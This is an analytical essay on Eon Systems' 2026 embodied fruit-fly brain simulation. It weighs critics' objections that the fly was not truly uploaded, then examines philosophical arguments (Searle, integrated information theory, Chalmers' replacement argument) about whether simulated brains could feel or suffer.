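Collins wanted virtual insects to have bodies, and in March 2026 Eon Systems, a small San Francisco company that hopes to upload human beings, gave one to the Shiu model. Michael Andregg, Eon's chief executive, himself raised the question of what the fly might feel, and said that people who build such things have to care about them. His critics gave the best reasons for doubting that the fly feels anything, although they were disputing whether Eon had copied a fly, not whether it could suffer.

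### The announcement

Eon's co-founder Alexander Wissner-Gross posted a video on X in early March. It shows a virtual fly walking over sand, stopping to clean its antennae and then eating slices of banana, beside flickering dots that form the shape of a fly's brain. In the accompanying text, which Human Progress reposted, he attributed the behaviours to "the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics".

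In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, published on 8 March, Andregg (2026) called the result "a real uploaded animal". He wrote that nobody knows what the fly experiences, but that Eon took seriously the possibility that it experiences something and was working to give it "a rich environment, not just a test box". He added that care for such beings "starts now, at the smallest scale." He thanked advisers including Sandberg, who in 2013 had called for virtual animals to have a good quality of life, and Larson of OpenWorm.

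Millions of people saw the posts. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis called the fly a living being. A reporter from The Verge asked Andregg whether he stood by his claim, and he said yes. He told the site that Eon and its academic collaborators thought the fly was "conscious in a limited sense, it can smell, see, taste, etc." (*No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer*, 2026). He also described it as a minimum viable product, a start-up term for the simplest working version of a product.

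That is a stronger claim than the one in his thread, and Eon's account of the system gives it little support. In the video, the fly finds its food by taste. Its vision has almost no effect on its behavior, and Eon describes no role for smell in the demonstration. Responding to a taste does not require consciousness, since a chemical sensor can do it. Even if the fly were conscious of tastes, it might be unable to suffer.

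Wright reports in *Could This AI-Simulated Brain Lead to Human Mind-Uploading?* that Eon expects a perfect simulation of a human brain to be conscious. The neuroscientist Karl Friston told Wright that this was a category error. Andregg seems to have applied Eon's view to a very imperfect simulation of a fly.

As of early October 2026, Eon does not seem to have said what the richer environment would contain or whether anyone had built it. Its technical account, published two days after Andregg's thread, does not mention the fly's experience or welfare. Eon did promise there a framework for specifying the fidelity of emulations. Such a framework could help people judge whether a model might feel, but it would not protect a model that did.

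A richer world alone would do little for this fly, because most of what it contained could not affect the fly's behaviour. Eon could more usefully have promised never to stimulate the neurons that signal heat and injury. This would be close to Sandberg's suggestion of removing pain signals, and Eon could keep the promise without knowing whether the fly feels anything.

### How the virtual fly works

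Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes combining parts that other researchers had already published. The brain is the Shiu model, and the body is NeuroMechFly, a virtual fly with 87 joints and a shape taken from an X-ray scan of a real fly. A physics program called MuJoCo calculates how the body moves and what it touches. Eon also used a separate model of the fly's visual system by Janne Lappalainen and colleagues.

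The program repeats the same steps every 15 milliseconds. Events in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, stimulate the corresponding sensory neurons in the brain model. The brain model then runs for 15 milliseconds. The program reads the activity of a few neurons in the model whose counterparts in a living fly carry commands out of the brain, and turns it into simple instructions, such as how fast to walk. The body follows these instructions for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses next.

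| Behaviour | What starts it | Neurons the program reads | What the body software supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking to food | Taste cues | oDN1 for speed, DNa01 and DNa02 for turning | Coordination of the six legs |
| Grooming | Virtual dust, which stimulates touch neurons in the antennae | Descending neurons for antennal grooming | Strokes of the forelegs |
| Feeding | Contact with sugar | MN9, which lifts the proboscis | The feeding movement |

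The brain model therefore determines when the fly walks, turns, grooms or feeds, but not how its legs move. The body's controllers had learned that earlier by imitating real flies. In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the ventral nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, control these movements, and Eon simulated none of them. Eon Systems compares its method to predicting where a car will go from its steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine.

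Eon acknowledges other limits. Its system reads only a handful of the more than 1,000 descending neurons. The team chose by hand how strongly each sensation should stimulate the brain and how strongly each command should move the body. Learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing. The team feeds activity from the visual model into the brain model, but calls it "decorative" because it hardly affects behaviour. The fly cannot yet flee from an approaching object, although the bodiless model activates neurons that trigger escape in response to one. Eon also warns against treating the demonstration as proof that a brain's structure is enough to recover all of a fly's behaviour.

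### Whether Eon uploaded a fly

Most of the experts who commented publicly said that Eon had not uploaded a fly. The most detailed objections came from the Carboncopies Foundation, a non-profit that Randal Koene helped to found. It promotes brain emulation, so it has reason to welcome a real upload. Its *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that a body already programmed to balance, walk and groom hides the failures of whatever brain controls it. The body still takes a normal step if the brain sends a badly timed signal, and even a random generator could appear to produce a fly's behaviour.

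The foundation also suspects that the virtual world is too simple to test the brain. The fly should groom when dust appears and eat when it reaches food, so there may be only one sensible thing to do at each moment. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an essay on the blog Preserving Hope, argues that the video would look much the same if a programmer replaced the brain model with a short list of rules (groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk). NeuroMechFly's makers had already shown it doing similar things without a connectome.

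Viewers could also easily misread the flickering brain, which looks more like a mind at work than anything else in the video. Carboncopies Foundation says the activity shown comes from Lappalainen's visual model. It therefore has very little to do with what the fly does.

Kenneth Hayworth, a neuroscientist who has long advocated preserving brains for future uploading, accused Eon of trying to take credit for an achievement that is still years or decades away. He wrote that fly researchers most lack a catalogue of how each type of neuron and synapse behaves electrically and chemically. He expects a future paper to claim truthfully that a fly has been uploaded, with more than 100,000 simulated neurons behaving as they would in a real fly doing the same things.

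Aran Nayebi, a machine learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told The Verge that Eon was "not even close" to capturing the fly's full brain, and that its model lacked details such as neurotransmitters and the strength of connections. This is slightly too harsh, since the Shiu model includes estimates of both, but Nayebi is right that these are not measurements of how a fly's synapses work.

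Alexander Bates, who studies fly brains at Harvard Medical School, said the claim of a real uploaded animal was not credible, and observed that "the fly does not fly". He wanted Eon to compare the virtual fly with real flies on clearly defined measures, and complained that nobody had explained Andregg's figure of "91% behavior accuracy". The figure matches the Shiu model's overall score, but that model is of a brain without a body, so its score does not show how closely Eon's fly walks, steers or eats like a real one.

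Andregg replied that there are different levels of uploading, telling The Verge that people will want a much higher one for themselves. Aurelia Song, who helped found Eon and advises it, called the fly a "partial upload" and compared the simulated brain to someone controlling a character in a video game. Song thought Hayworth had judged a one-line post as if it were a scientific paper. Shiu conceded more, agreeing in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that the fly is not a full copy and saying he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

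Song also takes the result as weak evidence that brains will be fairly easy to simulate. Simple equations running on a connectome produced recognisable animal behaviour. If they had produced nothing like it, that would have suggested that some subtle chemistry was essential. The inference seems reasonable, but the evidence comes mainly from earlier tests of the Shiu model, and the body adds little to it.

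The idea of a partial upload is too broad. As *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out, the Shiu model would have counted as one before Eon added a body, and so would any model that uses data on how neurons connect. Jonathan Birch told The Verge that nobody should speak of an uploaded animal, because emulating the brain leaves out the rest of the animal.

Eon's fly does not meet Sandberg and Bostrom's criteria, because it does not show the full range of its species' behaviour or reproduce what one particular fly had learned. It is a useful combination of existing models, but by the usual definition it is not an emulation of a fly. Eon Systems' *Upload the Human*, which appears to be a version of the company's home page, says that the model is not an approximation and contains no hand-coded behaviours. The technical account contradicts both statements.

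### A worm's brain in a fly's body

About two weeks after the video appeared, Bingni Brunton, John Tuthill and their colleagues posted their digital sphinx, the hybrid of worm wiring and a fly's body. Brunton already knew Eon's work because the company had approached her and Tuthill in early 2025 about a collaboration that never happened. Her team had begun the sphinx in December and finished it quickly once the video came out.

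The team simulated the worm's 302 neurons with connection strengths based on synapse counts, much as Shiu and colleagues had done for the fly. They gave the neurons graded responses instead of spikes, as in a real worm. The fly's body had 148 sensors that measured the angles and movements of its legs and trunk. The team mixed these signals at random and sent them to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, without trying to match each signal to a neuron that senses the same kind of thing, such as touch or stretch.

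At the other end, an artificial neural network compressed the signals from the worm's motor neurons into 16 numbers and turned them into forces at 42 points in the fly's legs. The team trained this network by deep reinforcement learning, a form of automated trial and error that rewarded it for matching the leg movements of real flies. Training changed only this network, not the worm's connections.

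The sphinx walked well, with realistic joint angles and coordination between the legs. Yet a fly controls its legs with more motor neurons than the worm has neurons in total. Tuthill and his colleagues concluded that a model can faithfully reproduce an animal's behavior without accurately representing its biology. They added that a random network could probably have replaced the worm's brain, since all the learning took place in the trained network.

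The team did not test that last claim. A reviewer for the journal *eLife* suggested testing it by replacing the connectome with a random network, shuffling its connections or using a simpler system that changes over time. The reviewer thought the team was right to challenge Eon but worried that the team's paper lacked rigour. *eLife* published the reviews beside the unrevised paper, which contains none of these controls.

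Two reviewers also doubted that the sphinx was as meaningless as its makers said. Worms crawl by bending rhythmically, and walking is rhythmic too, so training might have adapted a real rhythm in the worm's circuits to walking. One of the reviewers suspected that the worm's wiring would do much worse at a task such as visual navigation. The experiment therefore shows that realistic walking is weak evidence of a faithful brain emulation, but it doesn't show the same for every behaviour.

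Eon may have built its fly differently from the sphinx. The Transmitter reports that Eon also used deep reinforcement learning to join the parts, whereas Eon describes controllers that learned by imitation and connections that its team set by hand. If Eon's account is right, the sphinx tests a different method. But the comparison depends on the skill of walking lying outside the connectome, and it does in both models.

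The Shiu model had already passed one control of the kind the reviewer wanted. When its makers shuffled the connection strengths, its response to sugar almost always disappeared. Eon has not published a similar test of its embodied fly. Srinivas Turaga, who works on fly connectomes at the Janelia Research Campus, told The Transmitter that without more detail nobody can tell whether the fly's brain is more accurate than a random network.

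### What the fly's behaviour shows about feeling

People tend to attribute feelings to things that move like animals, and the video invites them to. The fly pauses to clean itself and hurries to its food. To count as evidence of feeling, though, a behaviour has to be more likely if the fly feels something than if it does not. In terms of odds,

odds after watching = odds before watching × P(behaviour if it feels) ÷ P(behaviour if it does not).

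Suppose someone thinks, before watching the simulated fly, that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance it feels anything. The body software would produce the same walking and grooming in response to any sensible commands, whether or not the simulation felt anything. The behavior is about equally likely either way, so seeing it leaves the estimate at 1 in 1,000.

Other behaviour could be more informative. A fly that feels might be ten times as likely as one that doesn't to start avoiding a place where it had met harmful heat, without anyone having programmed or trained it to. If the virtual fly did this, the chance that it feels would rise to about 1 in 100. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show why an act such as grooming can be better evidence of feeling in a living fly, which nobody programmed to groom, than in a virtual one.

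One of *eLife*'s reviewers asked how Brunton's team would have discovered that its model was useless if the team had not already known, for instance if it had used a fly's brain and wired the senses correctly. Eon's viewers are in roughly that position. They know that the brain's wiring comes from a fly and that the movements look right, but they can't tell from those facts what happens between the wiring and the movements.

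An input-output functionalist such as Pelczar might object that what happens between input and output does not matter. Even on this view, a good match in one short scene does little to support the claim that Eon uploaded a fly. A fly has many dispositions, including flight, courtship, escape, learning and changes of appetite, and Eon's fly has only a few of them. The sphinx, which only walks, has fewer still.

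The same masking means that calm behaviour is no evidence that the fly is comfortable. A state like pain in the model's neurons would be visible only if it changed the few neurons that Eon reads, and those can only make the body walk, turn, groom, feed or do the few other things the team has programmed. The fly could not limp or guard an injury. Anyone worried about its welfare would have to look at its neural activity, which is also how the Carboncopies Foundation wants researchers to check an emulation's accuracy.

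### Whether it could feel anyway

A simulation can still feel something even if it is not an upload and its behavior is uninformative. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Braathen reasoned that if Eon had fully copied a fly's brain, the copy should in theory feel pleasure and pain. Another user leaned towards agreeing, but became much less confident after reading Eon's list of limitations. For a functionalist, such limitations are a relevant reason to change one's mind.

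The best reason for thinking that simulated cortex could not suffer was that it had no body. Eon's fly has one, and its movements change what it senses, which changes the case a little. But nothing in the demonstration injures the fly, and it needs nothing. It walks towards food because a taste stimulates certain neurons, and it would not grow hungry if it never arrived, whereas even CyberChild could run short of food.

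The dust is the nearest thing to discomfort in the video. It causes activity in the antennae that makes the fly clean itself, which is part of what an itch does. But the fly learns nothing from the dust, cannot weigh the irritation against hunger, and would respond the same way every time. Most functionalists can conclude that this version of the fly very probably does not suffer, for the same reasons that apply to the model without a body.

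Andregg cannot easily use those reasons, because he wrote that the demonstration shows "how much information is captured by the architecture itself, rather than the neuron model". It would be inconsistent to tell investors that a connectome and simple neurons capture the fly, and then tell people worried about suffering that the model is too crude to feel what a fly feels. Andregg is consistent, since he makes the first claim and accepts that the fly may have experiences.

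An advocate could try to keep both claims by arguing that feeling needs finer detail than behaviour does, which may be true. But then a human upload that behaved perfectly might also lack feelings, and the advocate would need a test other than behaviour before promising anyone that they would survive as software. The advocate could more simply say that living flies feel nothing, but would then have to answer the evidence that insects feel pain.

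Eon's critics Hayworth and Carboncopies can consistently deny both that Eon copied a fly and that its model feels, because they say the model lacks, or has not been shown to have, internal dynamics that a finished emulation would have. Carboncopies says that the missing chemistry and timing may be essential to a mind but that it is hard to tell how much they matter, and it does not conclude that the model feels nothing. In passing, it lists what an upload should preserve besides control of the body: thoughts, memory, emotional valence and, "in mammals and certainly humans", conscious experience. The quoted phrase could suggest that Carboncopies doubts flies are conscious, but one phrase is not enough to establish its view.

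Six months later, on 3 September, *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain 2026) announced a map of a male fly's whole central nervous system, including the nerve cord that Eon's fly lacks. Within days, hobbyists were using it to play video games. Some people online said they felt uneasy, and one suggested that the virtual flies were being tortured. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) answered in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "virtual fly brains are not conscious". He points out that the Beat Saber fly had trained on a single piece of music and made little use of what it saw, and that other projects had trained a flexible program on top of the connectome. Like the criticisms of Eon, these facts show that playing a game is poor evidence of a working fly brain, but they do not establish that the brain model feels nothing.

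One of these projects comes closer to pain than Eon's demonstration. Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* (2026) reports that a developer connected the male fly's map to the shooting game *Doom* and stimulated two dopamine neurons as reinforcement whenever the player took damage. If the stimulation only makes other cells fire for a moment, as in the Shiu model, it does not do what punishment does in a fly. But if it changes the connections so that the virtual fly learns to avoid damage, the model gains a function whose absence is one reason Eon's fly is unlikely to suffer. A developer who wanted to follow Sandberg's principle could try training the fly with reward signals instead.

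## The argument that a simulated brain no more feels than a simulated storm is wet

Some philosophers and neuroscientists think a computer program could copy a brain perfectly and still feel nothing, because a simulation of something is not the thing itself. This argument would hold however good the models became, whereas the gaps in today's cortex and fly models give reassurance only until modellers fill them.

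### From Searle to Friston

The philosopher John Searle made the argument famous in 1980 with his Chinese room thought experiment. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers written questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. People outside think he understands the language, but he is only matching shapes. Searle concluded that following rules for handling symbols is not enough for understanding, and so neither is running a program.

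One reply is that the program might copy a brain neuron by neuron instead of following a phrase book. Cuda (1985), in *Against Neural Chauvinism*, quotes Searle's answer that such a program would be "simulating the wrong things about the brain", because it would reproduce the order in which neurons fire but not the causal powers by which a brain produces mental states. In his 1980 paper, Searle also made an early version of the storm comparison when he wrote that nobody expects a simulated rainstorm to leave them drenched.

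Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist in Montreal, applied the argument to virtual animals. He told the Harvard Political Review that a real waterfall is wet while a simulated one is "just squiggles", meaning lines of code. A computer applies rules that turn inputs into outputs, whether those are a weather forecast or a roundworm's movements, and Harnad thinks applying rules is mindless by definition. He likens asking whether a virtual animal feels pain to asking whether Google Translate understands language. In his view, a virtual worm could behave exactly as if it were in pain without feeling any.

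Wright reports that the neuroscientist Anil Seth compares people who expect simulations to be conscious with someone who watches a simulated rainstorm and concludes that the computer must be wet inside. Seth's *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* sets out his theory of what computers lack. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI*, biological naturalists hold that consciousness needs an organic, living substrate. The relevant features might include metabolism, cell membranes or the way an organism keeps itself alive.

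In 2026, after Eon's video of a virtual fly, Karl Friston of University College London told Wright that it was "a category error", a mistake about what kind of thing something is, to infer subjective experience from the simulation of a conscious system. His remark could mean only that the fact that a mouse feels does not show that a simulation of the mouse feels. Most functionalists would agree with that, because they would first want to know how the simulation is organised. The remark could also mean that simulations are the wrong kind of thing to have experiences, which functionalists deny.

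Friston also doubts that any computer could fully simulate a human connectome, because the brain constantly reshapes its synapses as it interacts with the world. That objection concerns whether such a simulation is feasible, and is no reason to think that a successful one would feel nothing.

### Which properties survive simulation

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A simulation lacks the physical properties of the thing it simulates, as a simulated storm lacks wetness.
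2. Experience is a physical property of brains in the way that wetness is a property of storms.
3. A simulated brain therefore has no experience.

The first premise is true, but simulations keep some other properties of the things they simulate. A phone can simulate a 1970s pocket calculator by copying the old chip step by step. If you enter 7 × 8, it displays 56, and it has really multiplied the numbers. A simulated chess computer really plays chess. But a simulated stomach doesn't digest food, and a simulated furnace doesn't warm the room.

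A simulated calculator still does arithmetic because calculating depends only on how the device's states depend on one another and on what you enter, whereas wetness depends on water. People can agree on both cases and still disagree about whether experience is more like calculating or wetness, so the storm comparison illustrates the second premise without supporting it. A functionalist could just as easily start from the calculator and conclude that a simulated brain does feel.

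*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (Kanai and Ma, 2026) adds that simulated water can do some of what real water does within the simulation, such as making a virtual body float or dissolving virtual salt, even though the computer stays dry. Harnad could answer that virtual floating and virtual pain are floating and pain in name only. But a flood matters to people outside the computer only if it reaches them, whereas a virtual mouse's pain, if it existed, would matter to the mouse.

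Kanai and Ma do not think that every simulation has the organisation of its original. They illustrate the difference with a tiny device that has two memory cells, x and y, each holding 0 or 1. At every step it receives an input u, also 0 or 1, and updates both cells at once:

new x = y and new y = x ⊕ u,

where ⊕ gives 1 if exactly one of the two values is 1. The device's output is x. Suppose both cells start at 0 and you enter a single 1 followed by 0s. The output is 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and keeps alternating, because the cells pass the 1 back and forth. If you reach in and hold y at 0, the alternation stops.

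Engineers could copy this device in several ways. A computer with two registers that follow the same rules produces the same outputs, and holding its y register at 0 has the same effect. A machine that looks up its output in a list of every possible series of inputs also produces the same outputs, but it has no y to hold. A third machine could use a new pair of cells for each step, so that signals only move forwards. To imitate holding y at 0, you would have to interfere with a whole row of its cells.

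Only the computer with two registers has the internal organisation that Kanai and Ma think a simulated brain would need. They conclude that anyone who denies consciousness to a simulation must identify some relevant structure it lacks. But they prove only that if consciousness depends on this kind of organisation, a copy with the same organisation has the same consciousness, and they acknowledge that this follows almost immediately from their definitions. Searle, Harnad and Seth reject the premise that consciousness depends on this kind of organisation.

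Seth can say what a simulated brain is missing, since a computer has no metabolism, but he then has to explain why metabolism matters to experience. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* accepts that simulated regulation of a body differs physically from the real thing, and that the difference might matter. It adds that this difference alone does not show that biology is necessary, because a simulated process may perform a similar function.

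### Koch and integrated information theory

Christof Koch has a more precise reason for comparing experience to wetness. He led the Allen Institute for Brain Science, whose researchers later helped build the simulation of the whole mouse cortex, and he co-wrote the 2020 paper by Billeh and colleagues that modelled mouse visual cortex. He thinks living mice are conscious but a simulated mouse on an ordinary computer would not be.

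When an interviewer for Communications of the ACM asked Koch whether a supercomputer that simulated the brain in all its biological detail would be conscious, he said no, because "consciousness is not about computation". In Live Science's *Minds Everywhere*, he compares such a machine to a simulation of the black hole at the centre of the galaxy, which does not bend space around the computer. GeekWire reported him saying that a computer could even wake up and announce that it was conscious, but that this would be "the ultimate deepfake".

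His reason is integrated information theory. Its creator, Tononi, starts from features he thinks every experience has, such as being a unified whole, and asks what a physical system would need in order to have them. He concludes that the system must have causal power over itself that its separate parts lack.

To measure this power, a researcher takes a set of physical units, such as neurons or transistors, and works out how its present state constrains its own past and future states. The researcher then compares every possible way of dividing the set and finds the one that loses the least of this constraint. That smallest loss is roughly the system's integrated information, written Φ (phi). If some division loses nothing, Φ is zero and the system is only a collection of parts.

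Under the theory, only complexes have experiences. A complex is a set of units with more integrated information than any set that overlaps with it. Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness*, describe a network of five small groups of units that influence one another. Each group has integrated information (Φ) of 0.19, while the whole network has 0.03. The theory therefore implies that there are five tiny experiences and no larger one. It also implies, for the same reason, that two people in conversation do not form a third mind.

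Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, including Tononi and Koch, applied these rules to a computer in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (2024). *Only what exists can cause* (2022) describes the example, in which a simple computer of 117 gates simulated a system of four logic gates called PQRS. The two were functionally equivalent.

The four gates form a single complex. The computer as a whole has a Φ of zero, although it does everything that the four gates do. It breaks up into smaller complexes, such as the clock and the memory registers. These have a little integrated information, but the structure of that information would be the same whatever the computer was simulating. Findlay and colleagues found that the result holds whatever the target system does, and *Only what exists can cause* adds that it holds whatever the size of the target or the computer.

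If this argument is right, emulating an injured mouse would create no pain. The computer would have the same faint experiences, if any, as it has when forecasting the weather.

Koch's claims in interviews are more confident than those in the papers. In 2015 he and Tononi wrote only that they suspected a computer running a brain simulation would break up into many small complexes. Their main reason was that each component in a digital circuit connects directly to few others. Findlay and colleagues say that a computer could "possibly" simulate the neurons in our brains without reproducing our experience. Nobody has calculated Φ for a supercomputer or a brain.

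### Whether the theory is right

The theory has some experimental support. Researchers send a magnetic pulse into the cortex and measure how complex the brain's response is. Tononi and Koch report that the response is widespread and varied in conscious people, and local or stereotyped in deep sleep and under several anaesthetics. The measure had correctly identified every conscious person tested by then.

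This is good evidence that consciousness in people is related to integration. But all those people had living brains, in which physical connections and the functions they perform change together. A functionalist would expect the same readings, so the experiments cannot show whether a simulation would lose what matters for consciousness.

It may be impossible to test whether an emulation feels or only simulates feeling. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) compares three systems of three units each that perform the same function. In one, signals travel only forwards from one unit to the other two, so the system splits into two minimal complexes. Tononi and Koch accept that, for a limited number of steps, a much larger network without feedback loops could match the behaviour of any network that has them. The larger network would have no integrated information, but it would produce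 the same reports of feelings as the original.

In 2019, Adrien Doerig and colleagues turned this into an objection known as the unfolding argument. If both networks give the same reports in every experiment, no experiment that relies on reports can show that only one of them is conscious. Tononi and Koch would answer that scientists often test a theory where they can and extend it to cases they cannot test. That is reasonable if the theory has beaten its rivals in the cases they can test, but functionalists make the same predictions in those cases.

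The theory also has odd consequences. A simple circuit with a light sensor and one memory element would have a trace of experience. A brain whose neurons were almost all silent could be conscious, if they were able to fire. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* allows that a system whose state never changes might experience "pure presence". These consequences don't prove the theory false, but someone who rejects emulated minds because they sound absurd will find this theory no less absurd.

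Kanai and Ma question two rules of integrated information theory. Supporters of the theory analyse a computer by treating its hardware elements as the units, but a unit might instead be a combination of elements that better captures how the system works. The theory also has a rule, called exclusion, that allows experience only at the level of detail with the most integrated information. Without exclusion, a simulated mouse might have experiences at the level of its simulated neurons even if the transistors formed separate complexes of their own. Kanai and Ma point out that the theory's conclusion about simulations depends on exclusion, but they do not claim to have refuted it.

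### Neuromorphic hardware

Koch's argument does not apply to every machine. Neuromorphic chips have circuits that imitate the physical arrangement of neurons and synapses. In the purest design, each artificial neuron is a separate circuit that sends signals directly to others, without a central processor. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), which defends integrated information theory, accepts that a silicon brain with a causal structure very like a natural brain's would be conscious in the same sense that people are.

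Koch agrees. He told GeekWire's audience that brain-like hardware could reopen the question, and mentioned IBM's TrueNorth chip. The summary of his talk *Is a Turing test for intelligence equivalent to a Turing test for consciousness?* makes the stronger claim that building human-level consciousness requires neuromorphic computers. An earlier draft of *AI and Consciousness* describes integrated information theory as potentially more liberal about machine consciousness than its rivals, since engineers could easily design hardware with as much integrated information as they liked.

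A laboratory that relies on Koch's argument therefore has to keep checking its hardware. Suppose it ran a faithful mouse model on an ordinary supercomputer and then moved the model to neuromorphic chips to save electricity. The virtual mouse would behave as before, so the researchers could not tell from its behaviour whether it had begun to feel. They could not rely on the manufacturer's "neuromorphic" label either, because a chip that shares one physical circuit among many simulated neurons might still break up into small complexes.

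### Chalmers's replacement argument

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, gives functionalists their best-known reason for thinking that experience is like calculation rather than wetness. He first defines an organisation as a number of components, the states each can be in, and the rules by which each component's next state depends on the others and on outside inputs. A physical system has that organisation if it has parts that really affect one another in the same pattern.

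In a chain of three neurons, the first excites the second and the second excites the third. A computer model of the chain stores each neuron's voltage in a memory location. When the first stored value changes, electrical events in the processor change the second, and a different first value would have produced a different second value. In a film of the neurons, one frame does not cause the next, so scratching out the first neuron in one frame does not alter the next frame. According to Chalmers, the computer can share the neurons' organisation but the film cannot.

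A detailed simulation of a storm could share the storm's organisation in the same way and still be dry. So Chalmers needs a separate argument that experience depends on organisation, and he offers two thought experiments.

Suppose that a silicon copy of you, with the same organisation down to single neurons, would feel nothing. Surgeons could then turn you into that copy by replacing your neurons one at a time with chips that respond to and send the same signals, until only chips remain. Throughout, you have a throbbing headache and are watching a basketball game, with players in bright red and yellow. By assumption, nobody is experiencing the game or the headache at the end.

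If your experience stopped suddenly, replacing a single neuron with a chip would switch it off, and putting the neuron back would switch it on again. Chalmers thinks this would require a jump unlike anything in the known laws of nature. If your experience faded gradually, someone halfway through the replacement, whom Chalmers calls Joe, would see pale pink and feel only the mildest twinge in his head. But Joe's brain is organised as yours was, so he would still say, and in a functional sense believe, that the uniforms are bright red and that his head is throbbing. Chalmers finds it much more plausible that the experience never fades than that a rational, attentive person could be wrong about everything he feels.

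The argument from fading qualia (the felt qualities of experience) leaves open whether the copy's experiences are the same as yours. Chalmers addresses that with a second argument, from dancing qualia. If your copy saw blue where you see red, the series would contain two systems that differed in no more than a tenth of their parts and yet saw noticeably different colours, because nobody can get from red to blue in ten unnoticeable steps. Surgeons could install the silicon version of that tenth in your head beside the original tissue, with a switch between them. Each flick would change your experience from red to blue or back, but you wouldn't notice, because your brain's organisation would stay the same. By the same reasoning, if silicon turned agony into comfort, you could pass from one to the other without noticing.

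### Objections to the replacement argument

Searle imagined instead that as chips replace your neurons, you go blind and want to cry out, but you hear your own voice calmly say that you see a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in the brain could account for this panic. The remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did before, and Searle would be unlikely to attribute the panic to the chips.

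Other critics point to people who are blind but insist that they can see. Chalmers answers that those patients' reasoning is impaired, whereas Joe reasons as well as you do. Another objection is that any argument from small steps is suspect. Chalmers replies that he accepts the possibility of a continuum and rejects the intermediate cases for an independent reason, which is that Joe would have to be extraordinarily wrong about his own experience.

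Bostrom's idea that experience can come in fractions may offer another way to avoid concluding that Joe is mistaken. Bostrom himself says that the idea affects what people should conclude from fading qualia. Perhaps the amount of Joe's experience shrinks while its character stays the same, so he is still right to say that the red is bright. However, it is hard to say what having half of a bright red experience would mean.

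A critic could also doubt that chips can do what neurons do. Mogensen notes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that Chalmers's principle is compatible with only systems made of cells being conscious, because the laws of nature might prevent other materials from having the right organisation. Chalmers accepts this. It offers little reassurance to an advocate of emulation, because an emulation without that organisation would also have failed as a copy.

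Performing the operation could not settle the matter, because Chalmers has designed the chips so that the patient would report no change whether or not the experience had changed. He thinks this report would be hard to dispute as evidence, but it favours neither side.

The argument also fits animals less well than people. Joe's case is implausible because he judges his own experience and gets it wrong. A mouse with half its brain replaced probably makes no such judgements, so its experience could fade without the mouse being mistaken about anything. A functionalist can still argue from people to mice, because it would be odd if experience depended on organisation in one mammal and on biological material in another. But this requires an extra inference, which is harder to justify for flies.

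Koch can accept much of the argument. A brain of separate chips, each connected like the neuron it replaced, might keep the brain's causal structure, and integrated information theory would then count it as conscious. He and Chalmers disagree about what happens when one processor does the work of all the chips. Chalmers imagines tiny people in place of the chips. They gradually take over one another's jobs and keep written records of each neuron's state, until a single person does everything, much as a processor works through numbers stored in memory. Chalmers sees no point in this process where experience would stop.

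Under integrated information theory there would be such a point, because the physical connections would change even though the pattern of dependence did not. Chalmers regards sudden jumps in experience as a serious problem for a theory, but Tononi and Koch already accept them as a prediction of theirs. They expect that if surgeons slowly weakened the roughly 200 million fibres between the two halves of a brain, a tiny further reduction would at some point suddenly split one mind into two. The replacement argument makes Koch's position less plausible but does not refute it.

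### Dennett, Lichtman and Harnad

Some people have a simpler reason to think simulations could feel pain, which is that the simulations would act as if they did. Harnad told the Harvard Political Review to call his friend Daniel Dennett, the Tufts philosopher, for strong disagreement. Dennett said the two had argued for decades with "no progress".

Dennett thought that behaviour was strong evidence of pain. He pointed out that people born unable to feel pain not only say so but also leave their hands on hot stoves. He concluded that a sufficiently complex model of an animal "would be not importantly different from the real thing."

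Jeff Lichtman, a Harvard neurobiologist who maps the wiring of brains, was less sure. He regarded pain as one part of avoiding harm, which he suspected began with the first animals that could move quickly. Asked whether an equation that behaved like an animal in pain would feel it, he laughed and said, "My gut tells me yes". He saw no clear reason why the equation was fundamentally different from an animal.

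Lichtman's remark is unusual because he supplies the kind of data used to make emulations. But it was a gut reaction in an interview, and his reasoning would mean that a very wide range of things feel pain. He and Dennett agreed that even microbes avoid harm in a way analogous to how people do. By that standard, a few lines of code that steer a dot away from a red square might also feel something.

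Dennett's example is too weak to support his conclusion. Human brains are similar, so a person's failure to respond to heat is good evidence that they feel no pain. That does not mean any machine that responds to heat feels pain. Worm wiring made a fly's body walk, which shows how easily a machine can produce lifelike behaviour by other means. A mainstream functionalist can disagree with all three men, because on that view whether a model feels anything depends on what happens inside it.

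The article attributes the disagreement to different axioms. Simulations cannot feel if computers only follow instructions, but good simulations can if behaviour is what matters. Harnad still needs to explain what brains do that is not also a way of turning inputs into outputs. Koch and Seth each offer such an explanation, so their versions of the argument deserve more weight than the waterfall version.

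### Who can use the argument

If Koch or Seth is right, early emulations on ordinary computers cannot suffer as the animals they copy would. Even a perfect copy of an injured mouse would not feel the mouse's pain, however many times a laboratory ran it. This would be the most reassuring reason to set aside the risk, because it does not depend on how crude the model is or whether the original animal feels.

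If simulated brains feel nothing, uploading would also be pointless for anyone who hopes to survive as software. The copy would have your memories and your voice, and it would tell your family that the procedure had worked, but it would feel nothing.

Koch accepts that the argument also counts against mind uploading. Nautilus' *What Counts as Consciousness* describes him as deeply sceptical that people can upload their minds. Seth, Friston, Harnad and Searle can also use the argument consistently. Eon Systems cannot, because it expects a perfect simulation of a human brain to be conscious.

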